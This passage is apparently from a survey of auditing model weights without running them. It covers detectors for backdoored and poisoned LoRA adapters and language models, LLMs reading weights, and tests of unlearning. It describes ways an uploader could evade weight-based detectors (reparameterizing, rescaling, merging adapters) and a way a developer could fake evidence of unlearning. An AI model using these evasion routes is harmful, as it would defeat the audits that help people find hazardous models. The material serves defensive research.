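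The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture, and it works less well on large ones. In IARPA's final report on the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, but that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large ones. They suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, but they also note that the comparison is confounded because larger models have more features and so need more training examples. Using a benchmark of more than 30,000 models, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) similarly finds that existing detectors that use no clean data fail on most pre-trained models.

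### Different weights, same behaviour

The order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so a given position in a matrix often means different things in different models. This breaks an assumption behind comparing weights across models. Two networks trained from different random starting points may develop similar neurons in different positions, even without deliberate shuffling.

Huster and colleagues measured the effect on another competition's models, all trained from random starting points. For three of the four tasks, their detector scored 0.54, 0.71 and 0.44. Sorting the entries of each matrix by size before training the classifier raised the scores to 0.87, 1.00 and 0.90. Sorting gives the same list however the neurons are arranged, but it discards the position of every weight. Those positions are useful for models fine-tuned from the same base model, because such models mostly keep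 its arrangement. On one such group, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

LoRA adapters have a different ambiguity. Call an adapter's two thin factors *U* and *V*, so that Δ*W* = *UV*ᵀ. If *r* is the adapter's width and *R* is any invertible *r* × *r* matrix, then

(*UR*)(*VR*⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = *URR*⁻¹*V*ᵀ = *UV*ᵀ

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, use this identity to design classifiers for adapters. In the simplest case, *R* is a single number. For example, the product of *U* = (2, 4) and *V* = (3, 1) has rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Doubling *U* to (4, 8) and halving *V* to (1.5, 0.5) changes every number in the file but leaves the product, and so the model's behavior, the same. A classifier that uses the raw factors may therefore give different answers for two equivalent files, and an uploader could exploit this without changing how the model behaves.

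Multiplying out the factors solves the problem but turns a small file into full matrices with millions of entries each. Singular values also depend only on the product, and they are more compact because there are at most *r* per matrix. However, they leave out the directions. Putterman and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of *U* reverses the adapter's whole change but leaves every singular value the same. Two adapters trained on different subjects could likewise have the same singular values.

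### Spectral detectors for language-model adapters

Several studies from 2026 classify adapters by spectral features, which are statistics of their singular values. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, such as the largest singular value and how evenly the singular values are spread. They trained a separate classifier for each of three models, a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per classifier. On 50 new adapters of each kind, none of the three classifiers made a mistake.

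The classifier detected backdoors that a word list would miss. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that when only 1% of an adapter's training examples contained the backdoor, the backdoor's output ("HACKED") was usually missing from the 20 words nearest to the adapter's strongest direction. But the adapters used to train and test the classifier had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognizes new examples of attacks it was trained on.

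In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used a public library of 13,300 adapters to test whether detectors recognize unfamiliar attacks. They trained each detector on three types of attack and tested it on a fourth. Their own detector calculates spectral features for each attention head, a subdivision of the attention block, in every layer. They compared it with PEFTGuard, which feeds the full weight changes into a neural network, and with a version of Puertolas Merenciano's detector that uses five numbers in total instead of 20.

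| Trigger type left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The five-number detector performed close to chance. Unfamiliar attacks only partly explain this, because it scored just 0.41 to 0.64 on three of the four types even when it was trained and tested on the same attack. Its simpler features or the different adapters must also have lowered its scores.

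Z-PEFT also failed on some unfamiliar adapters. It scored 0.999 on new adapters from familiar sources, but 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack from a more varied collection. When Pitzalis and colleagues held out adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that divides an adapter's width unevenly among the matrices, it scored 0.263, which means it usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. An auditor who did not know which method an uploader had used could not tell that the scores were reversed.

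Some checks need even less computation. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reduces an adapter to one number, the spread of its matrices' sizes, in under a second on an ordinary processor. An uploader can block this check by merging the adapter into the base model, unless the auditor has the exact base model to subtract.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) comes closer to detecting what an adapter learned. Paul made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained 14 of them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs were swapped, so eight adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six learned to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier separated the two groups perfectly, though on a test set of only five adapters. All 14 used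 the same random seed and 200 training examples, and within each group they differed mainly in how long training lasted. The classifier may have learned to distinguish two particular sets of examples, not harmfulness and unhelpfulness in general.

The classifier also separated the DPO adapters perfectly from the healthy ones. But the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, so the classifier could have been detecting the training method. Paul then tested it on adapters made without training, by writing a direction calculated from the model's activations into the weights. The classifier gave every one a lower score for harmful change than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. These adapters made the model produce gibberish, so it isn't clear whether the classifier would also have missed a working adapter of this kind.

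Paul found that the directions of the singular vectors influenced the classifier about ten times as much as the singular values' distribution and 30 times as much as their size. Size mostly reflected the length of training. If the directions also reflect subject matter, a detector that uses only singular values discards the most useful evidence.

The classifier's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the models complied with harmful requests. Most of this correlation came from the gap between healthy and DPO adapters, whose scores clustered near 0 and 1. Compliance reflects willingness, and the study did not test whether any adapter had added knowledge.

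### Screening image adapters

The study by Suriyakumar and colleagues comes closest to a real audit without outputs. They ultimately wanted to find adapters that specialize an image generator in illegal sexual images of children, but they began with legal material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult images, using three generators with 860 million to 12 billion parameters (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev). They chose each adapter's width, learning rate, training length and number of images at random, so that none of these would reveal which kind of images it was trained on.

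They compared two kinds of features. For the raw-weight features, they reduced each layer's weights to 256 numbers by random projection, which means taking random weighted sums of the entries. The alternative, Gaussian probing, uses the fact that these generators turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. The team ran each adapted model on up to 1,024 samples of noise for 30 steps, recorded the internal state *H* at a chosen layer, and averaged:

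features = average of *H*ₜ(Δ; ν) over all steps *t* and noise samples ν

Δ is the adapter's change to the weights. This is synthetic-input probing, because the noise passes through the model. For a small change, the shift in *H* is roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the internal state is to each weight. Changes that hardly affect the computation therefore have little effect on the probe, whereas the raw-weight features treat all changes alike. Rewriting the adapter's factors with the LoRA identity does not affect the probe, because the model uses only their product.

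Gaussian probing and raw weights both gave almost perfect AUROC and precision (the share of flagged adapters that belong to the target class) when adapters were split at random into training and test sets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gaussian probing had a slightly lower false positive rate. The team then left one ordinary and one adult dataset out of training and tested on adapters made from those datasets. Both methods still did well, though Gaussian probing was better on SDXL and raw weights were better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

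To find out why, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell individual datasets apart. Features that reflect only content should distinguish an adult dataset from an ordinary one, but not two ordinary datasets from each other. Gaussian probing fit this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, scoring near chance when both datasets were in the same class. Classifiers trained on raw weights could identify the dataset whether or not the classes differed. On SDXL, where Gaussian probing outperformed the alternatives, it seemed to use a mixture of content and dataset identity.

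The team concludes that classifiers trained on raw weights scored higher because they recognized datasets. Recognizing datasets could help even with one left out of training. There were only three adult datasets, and if they shared a drawing style or image quality that the ordinary ones lacked, a classifier could use it to sort the one left out. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because features that contain information about the dataset may also contain information about its content.

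A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about 1,000 SDXL adapters from CivitAI, where users choose their own settings. The adult adapters had twice the median width of the ordinary ones (64 versus 32) and twice the median learning rate. A classifier given only the size of each layer's change did about as well as one given the raw-weight features. They then rescaled the change in every layer of the test adapters to the same size, without retraining the classifiers.

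| Features | AUROC before rescaling | AUROC after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The false positive rate of the raw-weight classifier also rose by 20%. The team describes the rescaling as preserving what the adapter does, but that is only approximately true. The rescaling changes the product of *U* and *V*, which would stay the same if *U* were multiplied and *V* divided by the same number. The adapter therefore acts more strongly in some layers and more weakly in others, so someone using the rescaling to avoid detection would have to check that the adapter still worked.

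For the illegal category, the researchers handled no images and got access to existing adapters through authorized organizations. They compared these with ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI. Gaussian probing found every harmful adapter. The table's last column, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest true miss rate at which the method would still have a 5% chance of missing none.

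| Generator | Harmful adapters | Found | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 100% | under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 4.21% | 4% |

The classifier also flagged 2 to 4% of the adult adapters. Some of these may have been trained on illegal material, so the false positive rate for this group is unknown. Raw weights did much worse at separating harmful adapters from the others, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87. The team could use only four noise samples per adapter on FLUX, which may have contributed to the higher false positive rate there. If the FLUX sample contained 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult adapters, the classifier would have flagged about 42 ordinary, 19 adult and 74 harmful adapters, for a precision of about 55%.

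The harmful and harmless adapters also came from different sources, so they may differ in training software or settings as well as content. The researchers did not check for this by holding out a whole source in this experiment. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the groups are separable under these conditions, not as a prediction of near-perfect detection in practice.

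### One harmful upload in 1,000

Harmful adapters are much rarer on a real platform than in that sample. If a share *p* of uploads is harmful, and a detector finds a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, its precision is

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one upload in 1,000 is harmful and the detector performs as Gaussian probing did on FLUX, with a detection rate *d* of 100% and a false positive rate *f* of 4.21%. Out of 100,000 uploads, it would flag all 100 harmful ones and about 4,206 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged uploads that are harmful, would be 100/4,306, or 2.3%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the upper limit for ordinary adapters on the two older generators, there would be 999 false alarms and the precision would be 9.1%.

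A platform could not justify removing uploads automatically on this basis. The detector would still be useful as a filter, because reviewers would examine 4,306 adapters instead of 100,000. The law prevents reviewers from running ordinary behavioural tests on the flagged image adapters, but they could run such tests on models flagged for biology, chemistry or hacking.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To confirm that rate, an auditor would need to test about 3,000 harmless adapters without any false alarms. An AUROC can't replace this measurement because it averages over all thresholds, while a screening system operates at only one.

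### From images and backdoors to scientific knowledge

Some evidence suggests that a classifier can learn to identify the subject of a language model's fine-tuning data from the model's weights. Putterman and colleagues fine-tuned language models on different data sources and trained classifiers that could predict from an adapter's weights which sources it was trained on. But recognizing a source is the shortcut that Suriyakumar and colleagues warn about. A classifier trained on adapters made from one collection of virology papers might learn the journal's format or the way someone converted the files to text. The amount of data is another possible shortcut. Putterman and colleagues cite Salama and others, who estimated the size of an adapter's training set from its singular values. If the hazardous collections were smaller than the harmless ones, a classifier could separate them by size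 alone.

Backdoors are probably easier to detect than knowledge, because training on a repeated trigger tends to concentrate the change in the weights. Fine-tuning on papers about a dangerous pathogen mostly extends the model's existing knowledge of biology, and so does fine-tuning on papers about a harmless one. The resulting weight changes may differ only in a few details, even if those details are important to someone planning an attack.

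Image adapters are also a favourable case for Gaussian probing, because the generators in the study normally start from noise, and an adapter that specializes in one kind of picture may affect almost every image the model generates from that noise. Language models start from tokens. Replacing word embeddings with random vectors would put the model in states that no text produces, and random tokens would seldom form a passage about toxins. If an adapter's new knowledge affects the internal states only when the text is about its subject, averaging the response to noise could miss it completely.

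All these methods also depend on labelled examples. Getting them is manageable for adapters, although someone has to train the hazardous ones, but close to impossible at present for knowledge acquired in pretraining. Huster and colleagues estimate that an auditor would need about 50 models of the same architecture, some of them pretrained without the hazardous subject. Nobody is going to train 50 versions of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro for an audit. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work on pretrained models at all. For now, classifiers are a way to check whether fine-tuning added hazardous knowledge.

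Researchers could directly test whether these classifiers transfer to detecting knowledge by using hundreds of hazardous and harmless language-model adapters, which a test of weight subtraction would also need. They would have to hold out whole journals, research groups and organisms, and match the two classes for size and training settings. They should also check whether the classifier can tell two harmless sources apart. If it can do so as easily as it separates hazardous from harmless papers, a high score is no evidence that it has detected hazardous knowledge.

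## Language models that read weights

A classifier gives the auditor one score per model and usually needs labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for. A language model that could read weights would be more flexible, because the auditor could ask it in plain words what another network has learned. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the fine-tuned model describes its own training. In late 2026, several researchers instead used a separate language model to read the weights. One team trained a model for the task, and the others gave the weights as text to a general-purpose model.

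### A reader trained for the task

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to read the weights of tiny one-layer transformers that sort short sequences of tokens into ten classes. Qwen normally receives each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The team cut every weight matrix of the small transformer into rows of 8 or 16 numbers and trained a linear layer to turn each row into a vector of the same length as Qwen's token vectors. They tagged each row with the matrix it came from, then gave Qwen all the converted rows along with a question in English.

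The reader model's first task was to predict the small network's output for a given input. Each training step used a different network, so the reader couldn't succeed by memorizing one and had to learn to multiply a matrix by a vector. On that operation alone, its accuracy stayed around chance (10%) for some 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92%.

A whole MLP block, which computes *h* + *W*_down · φ(*W*_up · *h*), was harder, and the reader's accuracy stopped improving at 45%. Because the sum includes *h* itself, much of the answer can be predicted without the matrices, and a classifier that uses only *h* scores 45.1%. The reader learned this shortcut and never learned to use the matrices.

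Kabra and colleagues then had the reader do one matrix multiplication at a time, five for each run of the small network, while ordinary code did the steps in between. This version predicted the outputs of unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy. The reader could evidently extract the numbers it needed from the weights but could not chain several operations in one pass. This is only a proof of principle, since ordinary code could also do the multiplications, exactly and with far less compute.

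For auditing, the team trained the reader to answer 17 types of question about a network's weights, such as whether it contains dead neurons. The roughly 4,400 training networks had deliberate but harmless defects, and none had a backdoor. The team then asked the reader 13 questions about each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks and combined the answers into a suspicion score. The AUROC was 0.93 for a standard backdoor. It was 0.81 for a mixture of four types, with the following breakdown.

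| Backdoor | Trained reader | Statistic based on attention matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Same, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| Trigger at the start, trained in very weakly | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The reader did better than the statistic on unfamiliar attacks. Unlike most statistical trojan detectors, it also needed no backdoored examples. But it probably used statistics of the weights rather than working out what the network does. Its score on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when the team started from the version that had learned to simulate networks.

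When the reader caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks. At those rates, if one upload in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 0.5% of the flagged uploads would be harmful. The networks also had only about 2,000 parameters each.

### Raw weights as text

A general-purpose model can read weights without being trained for the task. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from MIT, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple computer game and asked which game it plays. With no tools, Astra answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence. It also recognized networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

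These networks are unusually easy to read. As Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*, the prompt labels the input channels by role, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Each first-layer weight also belongs to a known square of the game board. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to plot those weights as a heatmap, in which Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom.

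The answers depend on the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test three times per game, and both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were right in all 12 runs. When the team shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. The team then trained networks on new games. For Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player has to whack the mole with a separate action.

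A single successful run can overstate how reliably a model reads weights. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that this much smaller model correctly named all three games it had finished analyzing. When Goworek and colleagues ran it 33 times per game, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

Takehi and colleagues also tested Astra on language models. They trained three small models, each with about 7 million weights: one on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters, and one on English. They removed the input and output tables, so nothing in the files linked the models' internal vectors to particular characters, and let Astra analyse the remaining weights with Python. Astra named the right language in all six attempts, although Maier notes that it chose among three candidates and gave confidences of only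 48 to 62%. It also identified exactly which attention heads copy earlier text.

Using the weights alone, Astra failed the test closest to a safety audit in all four attempts. The test was to identify which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Astra succeeded on all three pairs when it could use activation probing to see which words the models attended to in texts it chose.

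The post's best-known result also involved running the model. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, testing its edits on practice problems, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edits mainly stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, so the weights already contained an ability that the low score did not reflect.

### Kundu's replication

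In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and asked most questions several times. Kundu also included ten untrained networks to test whether Claude would invent a purpose for them, and Claude labeled all ten as untrained. As another control, Kundu rearranged the hidden neurons without changing what the network computes. Kundu concedes that this was a weak test, because a model that reads row by row still gets the same numbers in each row.

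Claude did better than Astra on the sycophancy test, picking the right model from weights alone in six of six runs. Kundu had given it Python, the vocabulary and the embedding matrix *E*, which made the following calculation possible for each attention head:

*C* = *E* *W*_V *W*_O *E*ᵀ

*W*_V and *W*_O are the head's copying and output matrices. The entry of *C* for two tokens measures how much attending to one raises the score of the other. If the entry for "B" and "B" is large, the head tends to repeat a "B" that it attends to. Claude found that late heads in one model copied answer labels, such as A to D, much more strongly than random tokens. It chose that model, reasoning that a sycophantic model has to repeat the letter the user suggests. This static inspection uses the same kind of arithmetic that produces word lists for single neurons.

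The score of six out of six overstates the evidence, because the test used only three pairs of models and Claude named the same head both times for each pair. Guessing would get three pairs right one time in eight. Claude also knew which trait to look for and that exactly one model in each pair had it. The fine-tuning made the trait unusually visible, since half the training data used answer labels and the sycophantic model only had to copy one. An auditor looking for knowledge of a toxin would not know which calculation corresponds to it.

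Claude answered "English" to the language question in all 15 runs, whether the training text was Python, Japanese or English, although it found the main copying head every time. It had estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the other two 26 to 38, which was a useful clue, but it explained the difference away.

Kundu found the same pattern with networks that perform simple control tasks. Kundu padded each network with unused inputs and extra outputs so that its shape would not reveal the task. The padded shape happened to match that of a benchmark called LunarLander, and Claude answered LunarLander in 26 of 28 runs. With different padding, Claude named another benchmark that matched the new shape in 21 of 28 runs. In the other seven, it mentioned the padding or unused inputs and answered correctly every time. The weights contained enough evidence to identify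 the task, but Claude usually relied on the shape.

### The right pattern with the wrong names

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) separated reading from recall more directly by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names.

Claude's local arithmetic was good. For example, it worked out from numbers near 0.729 that Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates. The network keeps running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each update, so 0.9³, or 0.729, of the starting value remains after three updates.

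Other networks had learned to classify photos from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The usual class order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six, and Claude found this division in the last layer's weights. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group's new position in the weights but named the classes from its memory of the usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

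Claude also answered "CIFAR-10" for all three networks trained on photos of fast food, with 45 to 60% confidence. Those networks classified only 53 to 58% of their test images correctly, so they may not have learned enough for Claude to identify their training data. Low accuracy cannot explain Claude's error on a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described that network's training data as animal photos and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most tests only once, so the error rates are uncertain, but Kundu's repeated runs show the same pattern.

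### What a hazardous-knowledge audit asks

A calculation on the weights can confirm structure that a language model finds in them, such as a copying head or a group of similar outputs. Naming the training data requires a further inference from that structure to the outside world, and the language model reading the weights can simply guess whatever is most familiar. An auditor who asks whether a model has learned about nerve agents is mostly asking for this inference.

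An answer drawn from prior expectation can be correct and still be worthless. Suppose 95 of 100 large models know a certain fact about nerve agents. A reader that always says "yes" is right 95% of the time, but it gives every model the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. It fails on the five exceptions, which are the cases an auditor needs to identify when a developer says that it has filtered or unlearned the material. The value of a "yes" as evidence is

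P("yes" | knowledge present) / P("yes" | knowledge absent)

and a value of 1 means that the answer tells the auditor nothing. Kundu's language test gives exactly this result. Claude said "English" in 5 of 5 runs on the English model and 10 of 10 on the others, for a ratio of 1.

An audit could borrow Ahmed's control by giving the reader a vocabulary list in which the names of toxins and spices are swapped. A reader that worked from the weights would attach its findings to the swapped names, while one that relied on expectation would still report knowledge of toxins. Hiding the audited model's name would not be enough to prevent recall, because its architecture may identify it and the reader may have seen the developer's claims about it.

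Better recovery of structure would not by itself solve the problem. Claude could find copying heads because researchers had already published a method for recognizing them, but nobody has described a similar method for recognizing knowledge of how to make a toxin. Large weights can also be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that a strong connection between two interpretable parts of a network may suggest a function even though the two are never active together on real data.

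A network is much easier to read when its weights were written as a program instead of learned in training. Astra can write the weights of a Breakout network directly, and Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to each translate one such network back into code without running it. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But the network was much simpler than trained networks are. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, and those acted as simple switches.

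### Finding the poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to a real audit. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one model in each pair so that it would write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and let it read the weight files but not run any code.

Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the team added the poison in a short extra round at the end, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

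Astra's reason for the ten correct choices was partly wrong. Some special tokens that rarely occur in normal text still had their initial vectors in the clean model but had trained vectors in the poisoned one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary.

Untrained token vectors could help audit what a model knows, since the vector for a token that never occurs in the training data should stay close to its initial value. If a specialist term had its own token, an untrained vector would suggest that the term was missing from the data. But few names of rare compounds or pathogens have their own token.

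The team tested Astra on LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, with mixed results. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases when it had to tell a lying or scamming persona from a harmless one. This is better than guessing, but the test used only two malicious and two harmless adapters, so the 32 cases are not independent. For adapters with a backdoor, Astra scored 13 and 17 out of 32 at two settings, about what guessing would achieve.

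### Scale, tools and reference models

Printing weights as text is impractical for current models. Kundu measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight, depending on the number format, and paid $4 per million input tokens. The table applies the lower figure to networks of different sizes.

| Network | Weights | Tokens | Cost of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout player | 17,253 | 45,000 | $0.18 |
| Ahmed's image classifiers | 125,000 | 325,000 | $1.30 |
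| Poisoned language model | 190 million | 490 million | $2,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 70 billion | $280,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 7.3 trillion | $29 million |

Besides being expensive to read, weights take up so many tokens that a language model without code can only sample them. A prompt of a million tokens holds about 380,000 weights, so a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need about 44 such prompts. The two files in the poisoning test would together take about a billion tokens. Some runs with Qwen 3.8 27B reached the team's limit after about 10 million input tokens, so they could have read at most about 1% of the weights.

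A language model that can run code can calculate on whole matrices and look only at the results. It chooses and applies static methods such as word lists, singular vectors and subtraction. Claude compared two Gemma models this way, each with about 100 million fine-tuned weights, for roughly $5 across all 12 runs. The title of a November 2026 study of language models as auditors of clinical prediction networks, *Computation, not weight access*, also emphasizes calculation. But tools do not remove the influence of prior expectations, since Claude had Python in all 15 runs in which it answered "English".

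Tools also make it harder to guarantee that an audit uses only the weights, because a reader with the weights and Python could run the model. Kundu prohibited this and checked the transcripts for violations. An early version of Kundu's sandbox, the isolated environment in which Claude's code ran, would have let Claude open other models on the same computer, including the base Gemma model. Kundu closed this gap before the sycophancy test and found no sign that Claude had used it. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, limits computation to prevent trial and error. It describes the ability to do these tasks as still in its "infant phase".

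A reference model would probably help more than a larger prompt. The untouched tokens in the poisoning test stood out because Astra had a clean model to compare against. In the harder version, where the poison came at the end, the two models differed by small changes spread over all the weights. Astra could not subtract one file from the other without code. With Python, it could have isolated those changes in one step and then applied the methods for interpreting a weight difference.

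For knowledge from pretraining, the reader would need the same kind of matched pair that a test of the topic search needs, and none of these experiments provided one. Researchers could start with 190-million-parameter models, a size the Turing Institute team trained from scratch for its test, and a harmless subject such as the rules of an obscure sport. They would also need pairs in which neither model had learned the subject, so that "neither" was sometimes the right answer.

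## Checking whether unlearning removed knowledge

An auditor checking whether unlearning worked often has a reference model, because the developer started from a finished model and may have published it. Auditors looking for knowledge learned in pretraining lack such a reference. With both models, the auditor can subtract one model's weights from the other's and run the same tests on each. Interpreting the results is harder, because a model can stop answering questions about a topic while retaining the knowledge.

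### How unlearning changes the weights

Most unlearning methods train the model on two collections of text. The forget set contains material the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and the retain set contains material it should keep, such as ordinary biology.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which the makers of WMDP published with their benchmark, changes the model's internal states. It picks a random direction *u* and trains the model to produce that direction at a chosen layer whenever it reads forget text. If *h*(*x*) is the state at that layer for a text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the state in the original model, RMU minimizes

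‖*h*(*x*_forget) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(*x*_retain) − *h*₀(*x*_retain)‖²

The first term pushes all forget text toward nearly the same meaningless state, whose length is set by *c*, so the later layers get little usable information from it. The second term keeps the states for retain text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term depends on where the model stores its facts.

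The original version of RMU trains weights in only three neighbouring layers. When *c* is large, the error at the chosen layer points mostly along *u* for every forget text, so the weight changes should build up in a few channels that write *u*. Because *u* is random, the words nearest to it would be arbitrary, and an auditor would have to infer the topic from the channels' input directions.

Preference-style methods change the model's outputs instead. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats each answer in the forget set as one that a user has rejected. If *r* is the answer's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the original, NPO minimizes

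(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

At the start, *r* is 1. The slope of this loss with respect to log *r* is 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), which also starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the slope for an answer that is already 100 times less likely is only 2% of its starting value. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, does not weaken in this way. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes how it can make a model collapse. SimNPO simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model and using the average log-probability per token, so that long and short answers count equally. Developers usually add a term for the retain set to either method.

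These methods typically train the whole network but change the weights very little. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. For a Llama model with about 1.2 billion weights, the distance was 0.75 for NPO and 0.77 for RMU. If every weight changed by the same amount, that would be about 0.00002 per weight. Two methods with very different objectives can therefore move a model almost equally far.

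### Edited, about what, harder to reach, or gone

An auditor could report four different findings, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Can the weight difference supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights | Any difference between the files | Yes, but any fine-tuning also leaves one |
| The edit concerned a certain topic | The changed weights respond unusually to text on that topic | Partly, usually with help from running the model |
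| The knowledge is harder to reach | Lower scores on the topic, with other scores intact | No |
| The knowledge is gone | After further training, the model does no better than one that never had the knowledge | No |

Subtraction shows that training changed a model, but not whether that training was unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can tell from a model's text alone whether the model has undergone unlearning, even when the prompts are unrelated to the erased topic. This is a behavioural test because the classifier needs the model's outputs.

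For the claim that knowledge is gone, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning has removed the date completely, the final weights should be no different in that world, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them must be zero:

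*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

No auditor can rerun history to check this, and the definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Evidence that knowledge is harder to reach is much easier to produce, and a developer can even manufacture it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a statistic that a developer could show to someone who has asked for their data to be deleted. It measures how much less likely an answer has become:

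*G* = average over answer tokens of [log *P*_original − log *P*_unlearned]

If unlearning worked selectively, *G* should be high for the forget set and near zero for the retain set. The team tested 11 methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove some of those facts. Eight separated the two sets well enough to pass.

Tiwary and colleagues then trained the failing models directly on the statistic until *G* reached about 6 on the forget set, which makes each token roughly 400 times less likely. To make the final system answer more naturally, they let the original model write the answers and rejected drafts with a high *G*. This system behaves much like one that has forgotten, but the original model's weights still contain the knowledge. A company could use this arrangement to serve a model through an app, but it would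 offer no protection in an open-weight release, because anyone could run the original model without the filter.

### Finding the erased topic

Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch, their monitor for the strongest directions of a weight difference, to look for the topics that unlearning had targeted. They first measured the normal range on conversations unrelated to the erased topic, then asked each model questions about it.

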